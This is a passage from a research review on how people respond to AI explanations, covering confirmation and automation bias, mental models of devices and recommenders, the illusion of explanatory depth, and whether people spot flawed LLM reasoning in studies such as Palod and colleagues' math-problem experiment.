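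Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the confidence ratings as evidence of confirmation bias. They argue that someone equally open to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement. But the average change after contradiction, −0.09, combines two different reactions. In 148 cases, the participant switched diagnoses and was slightly more confident in the new one than they had been in the old one. In the other 176, the participant kept their diagnosis and their confidence fell by 0.36 points.

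Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that the asymmetry remains even without the cases where people switched. But leaving out those cases excludes the people whom the contradiction affected most. Those who remain probably found the AI's argument weak, so it isn't surprising that their confidence fell only a little.

People gave up their own diagnosis nearly half the time, so they don't seem to have been strongly attached to it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, could explain the switching on its own, but they think the confidence ratings and response times show that confirmation bias also influenced people. None of the diagnoses counted as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to switch.

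*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found large revisions when the AI contradicted people. Those who were almost certain of something barely revised their beliefs when the AI agreed, since they had almost no room to become surer. When it contradicted them, they revised their beliefs more than people who had started out undecided. Confirmation bias would predict roughly the opposite.

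These results are easier to reconcile with those of Bauer and colleagues if changing an answer is different from changing a belief. A person can accept an AI's diagnosis of one patient without revising their view of the disease. Similarly, the investors in Study 1 gave agreeableness less weight while the explanations were on the screen, then went back to their old habits. A high rate of switching answers may therefore be weak evidence of learning. Professional experience seems to matter too, since the police officers and mental-health professionals had more reason than laypeople to trust their own judgement.

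Agreement can also do harm when the user and the AI are both wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a tissue sample. When the AI's advice repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation, and to the pathologist it would look just like a second opinion.

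### When two explanations contradict each other

An explanation with points on both sides lets people pick the one they like. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, looked for this using true and false claims about COVID-19. A language model wrote one explanation about each claim's wording and another about who had made it and where. For instance, a claim might seem suspicious in one explanation because its language was emotional, but credible in the other because the speaker was a governor, who ought to know.

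In their first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims each. Those who saw explanations judged every claim both before and after reading them.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.7% |
| Explanation of the speaker and setting | 70.6% |
| Explanation of the wording | 73.1% |
| Both, in agreement with each other | 85.1% |
| Both, in conflict with each other | 60.6% |

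People did little better with conflicting explanations than with none, yet they rated conflicting explanations more useful than a single one. Gong and colleagues suspected confirmation bias. One of the two explanations would support whatever someone had first decided, and they could find that one useful and ignore the other. If so, people with conflicting explanations should have kept their first judgement more often than everyone else and become more confident in it.

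People in all the groups tended to keep their first judgement, with no significant difference between groups. Among those who kept it, confidence rose more with two agreeing explanations than with two conflicting ones. Gong and colleagues conclude that conflicting explanations had no special power to confirm people's beliefs.

This negative result is useful, but it doesn't contradict the findings about property experts. Gong and colleagues examined whether explanations agreed with each other, not whether they agreed with what the person had first thought. The reported reluctance to change judgements is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If all the groups were initially about as accurate as the people without explanations, at least 27% of the judgements in the most accurate group must have changed.

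In a second experiment, with claims about both COVID-19 and politics, 231 participants did not judge a claim before seeing an explanation. They judged it after one explanation and again after a second that agreed or disagreed with the first. When the explanations conflicted, they were right only 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 48% and 56% for people who saw no explanations. They could hardly have done that badly by sticking to their own opinions, so the explanations must have misled some of them.

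In written comments, participants described handling the conflict in different ways. One said the explanations had "reinforced" an initial inclination to believe the claim. Another still believed a claim but became less confident after the AI pointed out its emotional language, and a third felt unable to decide. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people judging bias in news articles, 35% of comments agreed with the AI's reasoning and only 8% strongly disagreed. The explanations often reinforced people's judgements but helped some reconsider, and they were more persuasive when they cited explicit evidence from the article. Participants' political leanings had little effect on their decisions, which suggests that agreement with prior beliefs was not all that mattered.

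### Do people read explanations that agree with them?

All of this assumes that people look at the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants barely read them.

The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades and unpaid fees. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. One group got no explanations. The others saw how much each item of data mattered, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

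To check that people were paying attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of those who were shown the instruction, 87% missed it. They had been taking the task seriously, since they were about as accurate as people who had done it in a laboratory. But the AI had agreed with all of them on that question, which was also the easiest in the set.

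Sokol and Flach claim that people don't examine the reasoning behind a prediction they expected, which would explain this result. The hidden instruction can't prove their claim, because no participant saw such an instruction when the AI disagreed with them. The response times are better evidence, because participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one.

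Even this has a simpler explanation, because people who had no AI explanation to read also decided faster when the AI agreed, presumably because they had less to think about. But the final choice took about four times as long with text explanations as with none, and agreement cut that longer time by about half too. Part of the time saved was probably reading time.

Inattention is a different problem from confirmation bias. A biased reader gives an explanation too much credit for agreeing with them, while someone who doesn't read it may still come away thinking there was some reason for the decision. An unfaithful "low income" letter could lead to the same outcome in both cases, but more careful wording would help only a person who reads it.

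People can look at an explanation without being influenced by it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye-tracking to study people working with an AI system for planning nurses' shifts. When explanations were on the screen, participants spent more time looking at the explanation area and less time looking at the plan. Several said they valued the explanations, but participants accepted no more of the AI's advice and were no more confident in their decisions than without them.

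When the AI disagreed with participants in the student experiment, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time overall. Compared with no explanation, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and bar charts by about 4.9, although both estimates are very imprecise. Participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch.

The explanations gave people only limited help in deciding when to switch to the AI's answer. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched 76.7% and 73.3% of the time. They found the explanations almost equally persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong, which is close to the case where Jin and colleagues proved that a person and an AI system together can't outperform the better of the two. Participants who had used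 AI before were harder to persuade. With the same text explanations, they switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

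## Does knowing how a system works help more than knowing how to use it?

The experienced AI users in Spillner and colleagues' experiment may have learned when to doubt an AI system without learning how it works. If so, experience improved their functional model (how to use the system), which leaves open whether a structural model (how it works) would add anything. Researchers were asking the same question about pocket calculators in the early 1980s.

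### From calculators to control panels

According to the review *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Young (1983) described two kinds of knowledge someone might have of a calculator. One is a set of pairs, each matching a task with the keys that perform it. The other is a "surrogate", an imagined machine that behaves like the real one. Some calculators give 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, because they add the first two numbers before multiplying. This result will puzzle a person who knows only which keys to press, but someone who pictures the calculator keeping a running total can predict it.

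The review uses "mental model" only for knowledge that lets people work out in their heads what an action would do before they take it. It describes people who printed files on a university computer without such a model, by typing two lines of near-nonsense from memory and changing only the file's name.

Donald Norman, writing in the same year as Young, thought people's mental models were generally poor. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues summarise his view in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020): these models are incomplete, unstable and unscientific, and people value usefulness over accuracy in them. But Norman also recorded many cases where a wrong model led people to make mistakes.

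In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; journal article 1984), Kieras and Bovair tested whether knowing how a device works helps people operate it. Almost everybody can make an overseas phone call, but very few people know how the telephone system works, so the benefit of such knowledge is not as obvious as it may seem.

The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal conditions and eight for malfunctions. Half of them first studied a description and diagram of the device's inner workings. In this description, the panel controlled the phasers on the starship *Enterprise*, and power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could fire the phasers.

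| Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures across three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 79% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, when one existed | 16% | 48% |

Kieras and Bovair deliberately put pointless steps into some procedures, such as trying to fire when a light already showed that the booster had failed. People who knew what the lights meant were much more likely to skip these steps.

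People took about 19 minutes to learn the model, and it saved them just under 13 minutes over the ten procedures. At that rate, they would have needed about 15 procedures to make up the time spent learning. This estimate doesn't count the benefit of remembering the procedures better, which they also did.

The model also misled people. Those who had it sometimes concluded that the device couldn't work and never pressed the firing button, even though pressing it would have fired the phasers. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the other group's. They also didn't always apply what they knew. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers didn't fire, which meant that the phasers were broken. About 80% of people with the model tried the other accumulator anyway, compared with 90% of those without it.

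In a second experiment, ten people worked out the procedures for themselves. The five with the model needed 7.4 actions on average to make the light flash for the first time, using a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the five without it needed 26 to find a procedure that takes five. People without the model improved through trial and error, and by their third round of malfunctions they needed about as few actions as those with it had needed in their second.

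Kieras and Bovair conclude that a model helps only if people can use it to work out what to do, and that its relevance matters far more than its depth. Kieras adds in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the *Star Trek* story was unimportant. There were no phasers or accumulators, only a laboratory computer that controlled the lights. The false story still helped people because it correctly described how the switches and lights depended on each other. By the same reasoning, a loan officer would gain more from knowing which inputs the lender's software scores than from knowing which programming language it is written in.

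### The display outside the manager's office

The control panel always followed the same rules, and everyone in the model group had to pass a test on them first. But users of an AI system usually have to work out its rules from what it does. *How it Works*, a 2007 field study by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, observed eight university office workers doing this over six weeks.

Screens outside four managers' offices showed, on a scale from red to green, whether each manager was free to talk. The system predicted this from sensors that detected talking, typing and other computer activity. It had learned to do so over three months in which managers reported every hour how interruptible they were. Some screens also listed up to three features that had most influenced the current prediction, much as a feature attribution would.

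In weekly interviews, the workers explained how they thought the system worked. They gradually discarded some of their wrong guesses about its sensors, though not always for good reasons. One ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother" and happened to be right. Another wrongly ruled out sound because the display hadn't changed after a conversation in the manager's office. Their ideas about how the system turned its sensor readings into a colour hardly changed.

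One worker believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When an interviewer asked why the display was red while the manager was free, the worker suggested that the manager had finished her task but hadn't yet pressed the key. The worker's screen listed the features behind each prediction, but the worker took them for the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. A more accurate list would have made no difference, because the worker would still have attributed the reasons to the manager.

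The features didn't help the other workers much either. Three workers came close to describing how the system worked, saying that it compared current activity with past averages, but two of them had never seen the features. Workers who learned of a new sensor from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next interview. Tullio and colleagues suggest that the information was too detailed to correct the workers' overall picture, since it listed the inputs without showing how the system combined them.

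A sample of eight people is too small to show how common such mistakes are. The system was also hard to learn from, because it couldn't detect whether the manager was in the office and sometimes showed an absent manager as free. A worker who saw that might reasonably have concluded that the display was unreliable rather than that their own theory was wrong.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

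Kulesza and colleagues taught some people how a system worked before they used it. In their 2012 study, 62 people used an experimental internet radio service called AuPair for five days. They could rate songs, explain why a song was a bad choice, or add guidelines such as "Strongly prefer garage rock artists". Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it used the words people wrote about artists to identify similar ones.

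Participants then answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve some goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. They also said how many of the four options they could rule out. The score was:

score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

A right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and confidence ran from 1 to 4, so scores could range from −24 to 24. The group that had learned how the service worked scored significantly higher, both right after the tutorial and five days later. Neither group improved significantly from using the service.

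The questions were about what to do, so they measured functional knowledge at least as much as structural knowledge. The result fits Kieras and Bovair's finding that people can work out how to use something from knowing how it works. A listener who knows that the radio matches artists by their descriptions can infer that a specific word such as "Merseybeat" will steer it better than "oldies".

The evidence that the extra lesson gave people more control is weaker. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists, and people who understood the radio better at the end were no more satisfied than others. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to think adjusting the radio was worth the effort, but their improvement explained only 7% of the variation in those ratings. The link between improvement and satisfaction was not quite statistically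 significant.

Kulesza and colleagues think that understanding the radio better made people better at adjusting it. But people may also have learned from adjustments that worked. The researchers point out that, among people without the extra lesson, those who made more adjustments didn't learn more. People who had the lesson may still have learned from their adjustments, because it could have prepared them to make sense of what happened. The radio also had music by only about 5,300 artists, and some people wanted others, which limited what anyone could achieve.

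The extra lesson did not discourage people. Of the 30 who had it, 22 ended the study more confident with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not.

### Faithful explanations, complete explanations, or both

In a 2013 study of 17 people with no background in computer science, Kulesza and colleagues separately varied how faithful and how complete explanations were. Each participant listened to up to eight songs chosen by a new recommender, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song.

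The recommender first found artists through the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes best matched the participant's. It then chose from those artists' songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, which used features such as tempo and loudness.

The most faithful explanations described the 100 trees and showed a few of them. Less faithful ones replaced the 100 trees with one tree trained to imitate their choices. The least faithful replaced them with a single feature, so a song might appear to have been chosen for its loudness alone. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners, how sure the system was, and a flow chart of the whole process. Everyone got a list of all the song features the system could use.

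| Faithfulness | Completeness | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores, and mostly high trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | 4 | Some of the worst scores, though more trust than with low faithfulness |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

The score was the number of correct statements a person made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, and the highest was 8.4. Only the people who got the fullest, most faithful explanations could correctly describe how the system chose songs. Kulesza and colleagues had expected those explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

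Explanations that were highly faithful but incomplete worked badly, perhaps because the 100 trees took up most of people's attention. Participants with the most faithful explanations kept going back to them and looked at the flow chart only about half as often as those with the least faithful ones. They also expressed more than twice as much uncertainty and need for more information. One said she was "still trying to grasp and understand this whole thing".

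Completeness seems to have helped more than faithfulness, but the simplest explanations reduced trust in the system. One participant couldn't understand why the system kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. The participant was right to be suspicious, because the explanation had left out most of what the trees used. A sceptical user can therefore notice that an explanation is too simple, but this one noticed only because the same reason kept appearing, and an applicant who gets a single refusal letter wouldn't see that repetition.

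Every participant at some point assumed the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list of features several times before asking whether the computer had access to the lyrics. She read the list again and decided the computer probably didn't. People may find it hard to believe that a system ignores something that matters so much to them, even when they have a complete list of what it uses.

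These results come from four or five people per condition, so one unusually good or bad participant could change them. Kulesza and colleagues designed the study to find out how people reason about a recommender, and it does that well, but it cannot establish that full and faithful explanations are generally best. It also didn't test what people could do with their understanding. People who understood the recommender better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its songs.

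### When a functional model is enough

One argument for functional models is that an explanation has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes to understand. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Bunt and colleagues in which users who had no control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any kind of explanation. A refused loan applicant may need to know only what would change the decision and whether they can contest it. A longer explanation can be worth the time for a loan officer who uses the software every day.

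Learning by doing can also be faster. In another experiment they cite, Rosson and colleagues gave programmers short explanations and had them try things out. The programmers learned to understand Smalltalk programs up to a hundred times faster than with traditional teaching.

Knowing how an AI system works may not be enough to predict what it will do. Gero and colleagues studied WordBot, a program that gives one-word hints so that a partner can guess a secret word. WordBot has access to a database recording that Paris is the capital of France and home to the Eiffel Tower. Someone who knew this would expect good hints for "Paris", but WordBot offered "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers had to study its hints to find out what it could do with its information.

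Next, 89 people played with WordBot online. Those who won more often had a more accurate idea of what it could do and were less likely to believe, wrongly, that it remembered earlier games. Playing ten rounds instead of five made no difference to how accurate people's ideas were. The study can't show whether a better mental model helped people win or winning improved their mental model. But the useful knowledge was about WordBot's behaviour, such as whether it remembers anything, rather than about neural networks.

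A functional model works best while the system keeps behaving as it has before. Suppose a loan officer has noticed that the software usually approves applicants with steady jobs. If the lender retrains the software and approvals change, the officer's rule of thumb will fail and won't help explain why. An officer who knew which inputs the software used would at least know where to start looking for the cause. That officer would still need to watch the software's decisions, because an input may have almost no influence on them.

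### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often don't know which of the two kinds of model they have, which makes it hard to choose sensibly between them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people rate their understanding of things like crossbows and rainbows quite highly, then lower the rating after trying to explain them. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) report in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that the illusion is weaker for facts, stories and procedures such as baking.

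People seem to judge their functional knowledge (how to use a system) fairly well and overrate their structural knowledge (how it works). One proposed reason is that a procedure, such as booking a flight, has a clear end, so people can tell whether they can complete it. An explanation of how something works can always go a level deeper, so it's hard to tell how much is missing. Another proposed reason is that people who can name the parts of a thing tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

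In the radio study, people who had learned only the controls rated their confidence in their account of how the radio worked at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the last. By then they were as confident as the group with the extra lesson, although they still understood less and their understanding had not significantly improved. Their confidence apparently rose because they had used the radio successfully for five days.

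Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with AI explanations. Participants played private lenders who saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A model of 100 decision trees made the predictions from seven features of each request. SHAP explanations coloured each feature red if it raised the prediction and blue if it lowered it.

Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing roughly which features mattered most and 7 meant also knowing how they interacted. Forty people took part with a researcher present and 107 took part online.

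| When they rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Over the whole session, 63% of the first group and 72% of the second lowered their rating. This was reasonable, because on average they answered fewer than three of the eight test questions correctly, and guessing would have given 1.86 correct answers. The online group was less confident at the end than before seeing any explanations.

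This differs slightly from mistaking a functional model for a structural one. Someone with a good functional model could have predicted the AI's outputs well, but these participants couldn't. They seem to have mistaken explanations of single decisions for an understanding of the whole system.

A made-up example shows why explanations of single decisions are hard to generalise from. Suppose software predicts a 60% risk of default for applicants with both a low income and existing debts, and 20% for everyone else. If all four combinations of income and debt are equally common, the average prediction is 30%. Shapley values start from this average. Each feature's value is the change in the prediction when that feature is learned, averaged over the possible orders of learning the features.

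For an applicant with a low income and debts, learning the income first raises the expected risk from 30% to 40%, while learning it after the debts raises the risk from 40% to 60%. Low income therefore gets 15 points, the average of 10 and 20.

For an applicant with a low income and no debts, learning the income first again adds 10 points. Learning it second adds nothing, because everyone without debts has a 20% risk. Low income therefore gets the average, 5 points. Earning more would not change this applicant's risk, but a lender who saw the 5 points would probably infer that it would reduce it. The lender would then have a false belief about the software, even though the explanation follows its formula exactly.

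One weakness of the experiment is that the online ratings fell significantly only after people saw their results. Anyone who learns that they got most of a test wrong is likely to feel less sure of themselves, even without an illusion of depth. The drop after writing an explanation is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil found, but it was significant only when a researcher was present. Those participants spent longer on the task, so perhaps people discover the gaps in their understanding only when they seriously try to write an explanation.

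Chatbots may also make people overestimate how well they understand other subjects. Aslanov's (2025) conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. This finding concerns the user's domain model rather than their system model, but an applicant who asks a chatbot how credit scoring works could become overconfident about both.

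### What could a structural model of a chatbot be?

A structural model of the control panel fitted on one diagram, but users can't learn a complete model of how a large language model works, because nobody has one. Its developers know its design and how they trained it, but they understand only part of how its billions of learned numbers produce a given answer. Users can't reliably fill the gap by asking the chatbot, because its description of how it reached an answer may not match what it actually did.

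Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites several recent studies of users' theories about chatbots. Brachman and colleagues (2025) found that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one. Jones and colleagues (2025) found that users misunderstand what a chatbot's different kinds of memory store. In focus groups held by Li, Kim and Lou (2026), people's theories affected how they dealt with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people increasingly see AI as human-like.

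Some of these mistakes have practical consequences. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks everything up will expect the sources it names to exist. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited earlier cases that an AI had invented. Many chatbots can now search as well as generate text, so users also need to know whether a given answer came from a search.

Lin's remedy is a simple structural model of the whole product, with the language model as one component. For memory, it separates three places where information can be:

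- the model's weights, which training sets and conversations do not change;
- the context, meaning the conversation and any other text that the product currently feeds to the model;
- outside storage, such as logs and user profiles, from which the product can add things to the context.

A user who knows this can work out that a chatbot may lose the start of a very long conversation but bring up something from last month, and that deleting a chat from the screen may not delete it from the company's logs. The user doesn't need to understand the chatbot's weights to do so. This knowledge meets Kieras and Bovair's standard for a useful model because the user can infer from it what to do.

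"It just predicts the next word" does much worse by that standard, though it accurately describes how developers first train these models. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of them predict the next word, so knowing that would not help anyone guess which would do well.

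A slightly wrong structural model can mislead users, as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows. Its official app filters answers on politically sensitive subjects, but some of the censorship is in the model's weights. The downloaded model therefore still refuses some questions unless someone has retrained or edited it. A user who thought the app's filter was the only censorship would wrongly expect the downloaded model to answer freely.

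Lin bases the model on how the products are built and reports no experiment showing that people who learn it use chatbots better. Two medical trials that Lin describes suggest that how people use an AI can matter more than knowing how it works. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI each assessed the patient independently before the AI combined the two assessments. With this procedure, doctors scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% using conventional resources, without having to learn more about how the AI worked.

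### Does structural knowledge reduce confirmation bias?

Kieras and Bovair, Tullio and colleagues, Kulesza and colleagues, and Chromik and colleagues measured what people understood, believed or could do. None of them tested whether people who knew how a system worked were less swayed by an explanation's agreement with their own beliefs.

Knowing how a system works could help in some cases. A loan officer who knows that the software scores applicants' browsers would be less likely to dismiss "browser" as a mistake when it appears in an explanation. One who knows that the software receives no employment data could reject "unstable employment" as an explanation, however sensible it sounded.

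But people can defend a structural model as stubbornly as any other belief. The office worker who thought the manager controlled the display used that theory of how it worked to explain away every mismatch. Expertise in the subject does not seem to prevent this either, since the property professionals in Bauer and colleagues' second study still showed signs of confirmation bias.

A direct test would teach one group of loan officers how the software works and another only how to use it. Both groups would then judge faithful and unfaithful explanations, some of which match their beliefs about lending. If knowing how the software works protects people from misleading explanations, the first group should accept fewer of the unfaithful explanations that match their beliefs, without rejecting more of the faithful ones.

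The choice of unfaithful explanations would matter a great deal. Officers who had learned the software's inputs should easily catch an explanation that cited an input the software never receives. "Low income" would be much harder to catch if the software scores both income and browser, because either could have caused the refusal, and officers can't tell which one did just from knowing how the software works in general.

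## Can people see flawed reasoning behind an explanation that makes sense to them?

A loan officer who can't tell whether income or the browser caused a refusal can judge only the explanation itself. Judging it is harder if a language model wrote it, because language models write fluently and use the kinds of reasons people already give each other. A feature attribution that names the browser looks odd, but a language model could explain the same refusal with a paragraph about tight household budgets that any loan officer might have written.

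Such a paragraph can be flawed in several ways, which are easy to confuse:

- The decision may be wrong, because the applicant would have repaid.
- The explanation may be unfaithful, because the software relied on the browser.
- The argument may be bad. For example, it may conclude that someone with $1,000 left over each month can't afford to repay $200.

Each of these flaws can occur without the others. For example, software might refuse an application because of the applicant's browser but give income as the reason. The refusal can still be sensible, and the argument about income can be a good one. So people who are bad at spotting one kind of flaw may still be good at spotting another.

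### Answers that people can't check

People who can solve a problem themselves don't need an explanation to know whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore gave high school graduates problems that were too hard for them. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges.

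One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The trick is that 1 ÷ (1 + eˣ) and 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1, so the denominator disappears when you add the integral to the same integral with x replaced by −x. Someone who remembers their school mathematics might follow this step but probably wouldn't think of it.

Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, which had got four right and four wrong. They had to say whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents each time they judged it correctly. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one of the following:

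- the reasoning text that DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering;
- a summary of that text by another model, similar to what most AI companies show their users;
- a one-sided explanation, for which a third model had to argue that the answer was correct;
- a two-sided explanation, in which that model argued both for and against the answer.

When the answer was wrong, the one-sided explanation supported a false conclusion, so its argument was bound to contain a mistake. But participants only had to say whether the answer was right, not find the mistake.

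| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.0% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.5% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 57.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% |

Half the answers were wrong, so these columns have a simple relationship:

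wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × correct judgements

The paper also gives a second set of figures for how often people accepted right answers and how often they judged correctly. For reasoning text, these are 76.0% and 60.4%, so the formula gives 1 + 0.760 − 1.208, or about 55% of wrong answers accepted. It gives 53% for the answer only, 58% for one-sided explanations, 47% for two-sided explanations and 52% for summaries. The discrepancies are too small to matter.

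People accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown. They had money at stake and knew enough science to engage with the explanations, but they mostly failed to notice when the reasoning was wrong.

### Were the explanations "persuasive but not informative"?

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answers could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones, and every kind of explanation seems to have helped a little. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. These figures don't quite support the paper's description of both as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

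Palod and colleagues also calculate what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that reasoning text and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but it was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

The sample is too small to show whether the reasoning text was quite informative or not informative at all. The gap between right and wrong answers was 15 points wider with reasoning text than without it, but the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points if we treat every judgement as independent. The paper's statistical tests compare each of the other conditions with two-sided explanations, so they don't test whether reasoning text is better than none.

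The evidence for two-sided explanations is also mixed. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones. In the same kind of regression, people judged answers more accurately with two-sided explanations than with none. But in both cases, a simpler comparison of the percentages is compatible with no difference. People also judged answers no more accurately with two-sided explanations than with reasoning text.

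It is unclear why two-sided explanations would work. In the integral problem, DeepSeek R1's answer was right, and the arguments against it only listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve the result. Yet people who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, which would be surprising if arguments like these only made people more suspicious. Perhaps the objections to wrong answers tended to be more specific, and some participants noticed.

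### When an explanation seemed to help

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. This is close to asking whether the explanation made sense to them. The following percentages are calculated from the figures Palod and colleagues report for each reply.

| Explanation | How often people found it helpful | Right / wrong answers accepted when helpful | Right / wrong answers accepted when not helpful |
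|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 83% | 79% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Reasoning text | 57% | 89% / 84% | 53% / 22% |
| Summary | 64% | 83% / 71% | 32% / 18% |
| Two-sided | 72% | 73% / 45% | 52% / 50% |

When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted wrong answers 84% of the time, almost as often as right ones. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 22% of the wrong answers and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, people instead judged answers better when they found the explanation helpful.

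This is the most direct evidence in the study that people miss flaws in explanations that make sense to them. It has a serious weakness, because participants gave this rating after judging the answer. Someone who has just decided that an answer is correct may judge the reasoning more favorably. The groups are also small, with only 51 wrong answers accompanied by reasoning text that people found helpful.

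The ratings were a poor guide to faithfulness. People were most likely to say that the one-sided explanations had shown them how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written those explanations afterwards, with instructions to defend whatever the answer was. People were least likely to say this of the reasoning text, the only one of the four that DeepSeek R1 had produced while working out its answer.

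Palod and colleagues measured how familiar each problem was to participants. People who said they might solve a problem with more time judged 64% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations, 52% with summaries and 47% with no explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve it did best with reasoning text, at 59%. But familiarity with a problem is different from a belief about its answer. People who said they knew the answer wrote it down before seeing the AI's, but the analysis doesn't separate out the cases where the two answers matched. The study therefore can't show whether people accepted explanations because the explanations agreed with what they already thought.

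### Reading the news with an AI

In *The explanation makes sense*, a study of news bias, 124 participants each read three short news items on the same story. They classified each item as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw a language model's label for the item, with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and classified the item again. The reference label for each item was its publisher's usual political leaning.

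Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and by about the same amount whether the AI's label matched the reference label (0.46 points) or not (0.45). The share of the time participants agreed with the reference label rose from 68% to 76% after they saw a matching label, and fell from 26% to 18% after they saw one that didn't match.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that people gain confidence from bad explanations, because the reference labels are only a convention. A conservative newspaper can print a neutral article, and two trained researchers who classified the items matched the publishers' labels for only 90% and 82% of them. A participant who agreed with the AI rather than the publisher's label may have read the article correctly.

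The rise in confidence could have other causes too. Nobody classified the items a second time without seeing the AI's label, so a second reading alone might have made people more confident. When the AI's label differed from the reference label, 55% of participants had already chosen the same label as the AI. They may have become more confident because the AI agreed with them, as the people in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' diagnosis experiment did. The reported averages combine these participants with those the AI contradicted.

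The reported totals imply that people whose first judgement disagreed with the AI's label switched to it in 42 of 144 cases, while those whose first judgement agreed with it switched away in only about 3 of 228. The longer explanations seem to have been more persuasive. People who had disagreed switched in 32 of 76 cases with a longer explanation, compared with 10 of 68 with a short one. The longer explanations didn't raise confidence any more than the short ones did.

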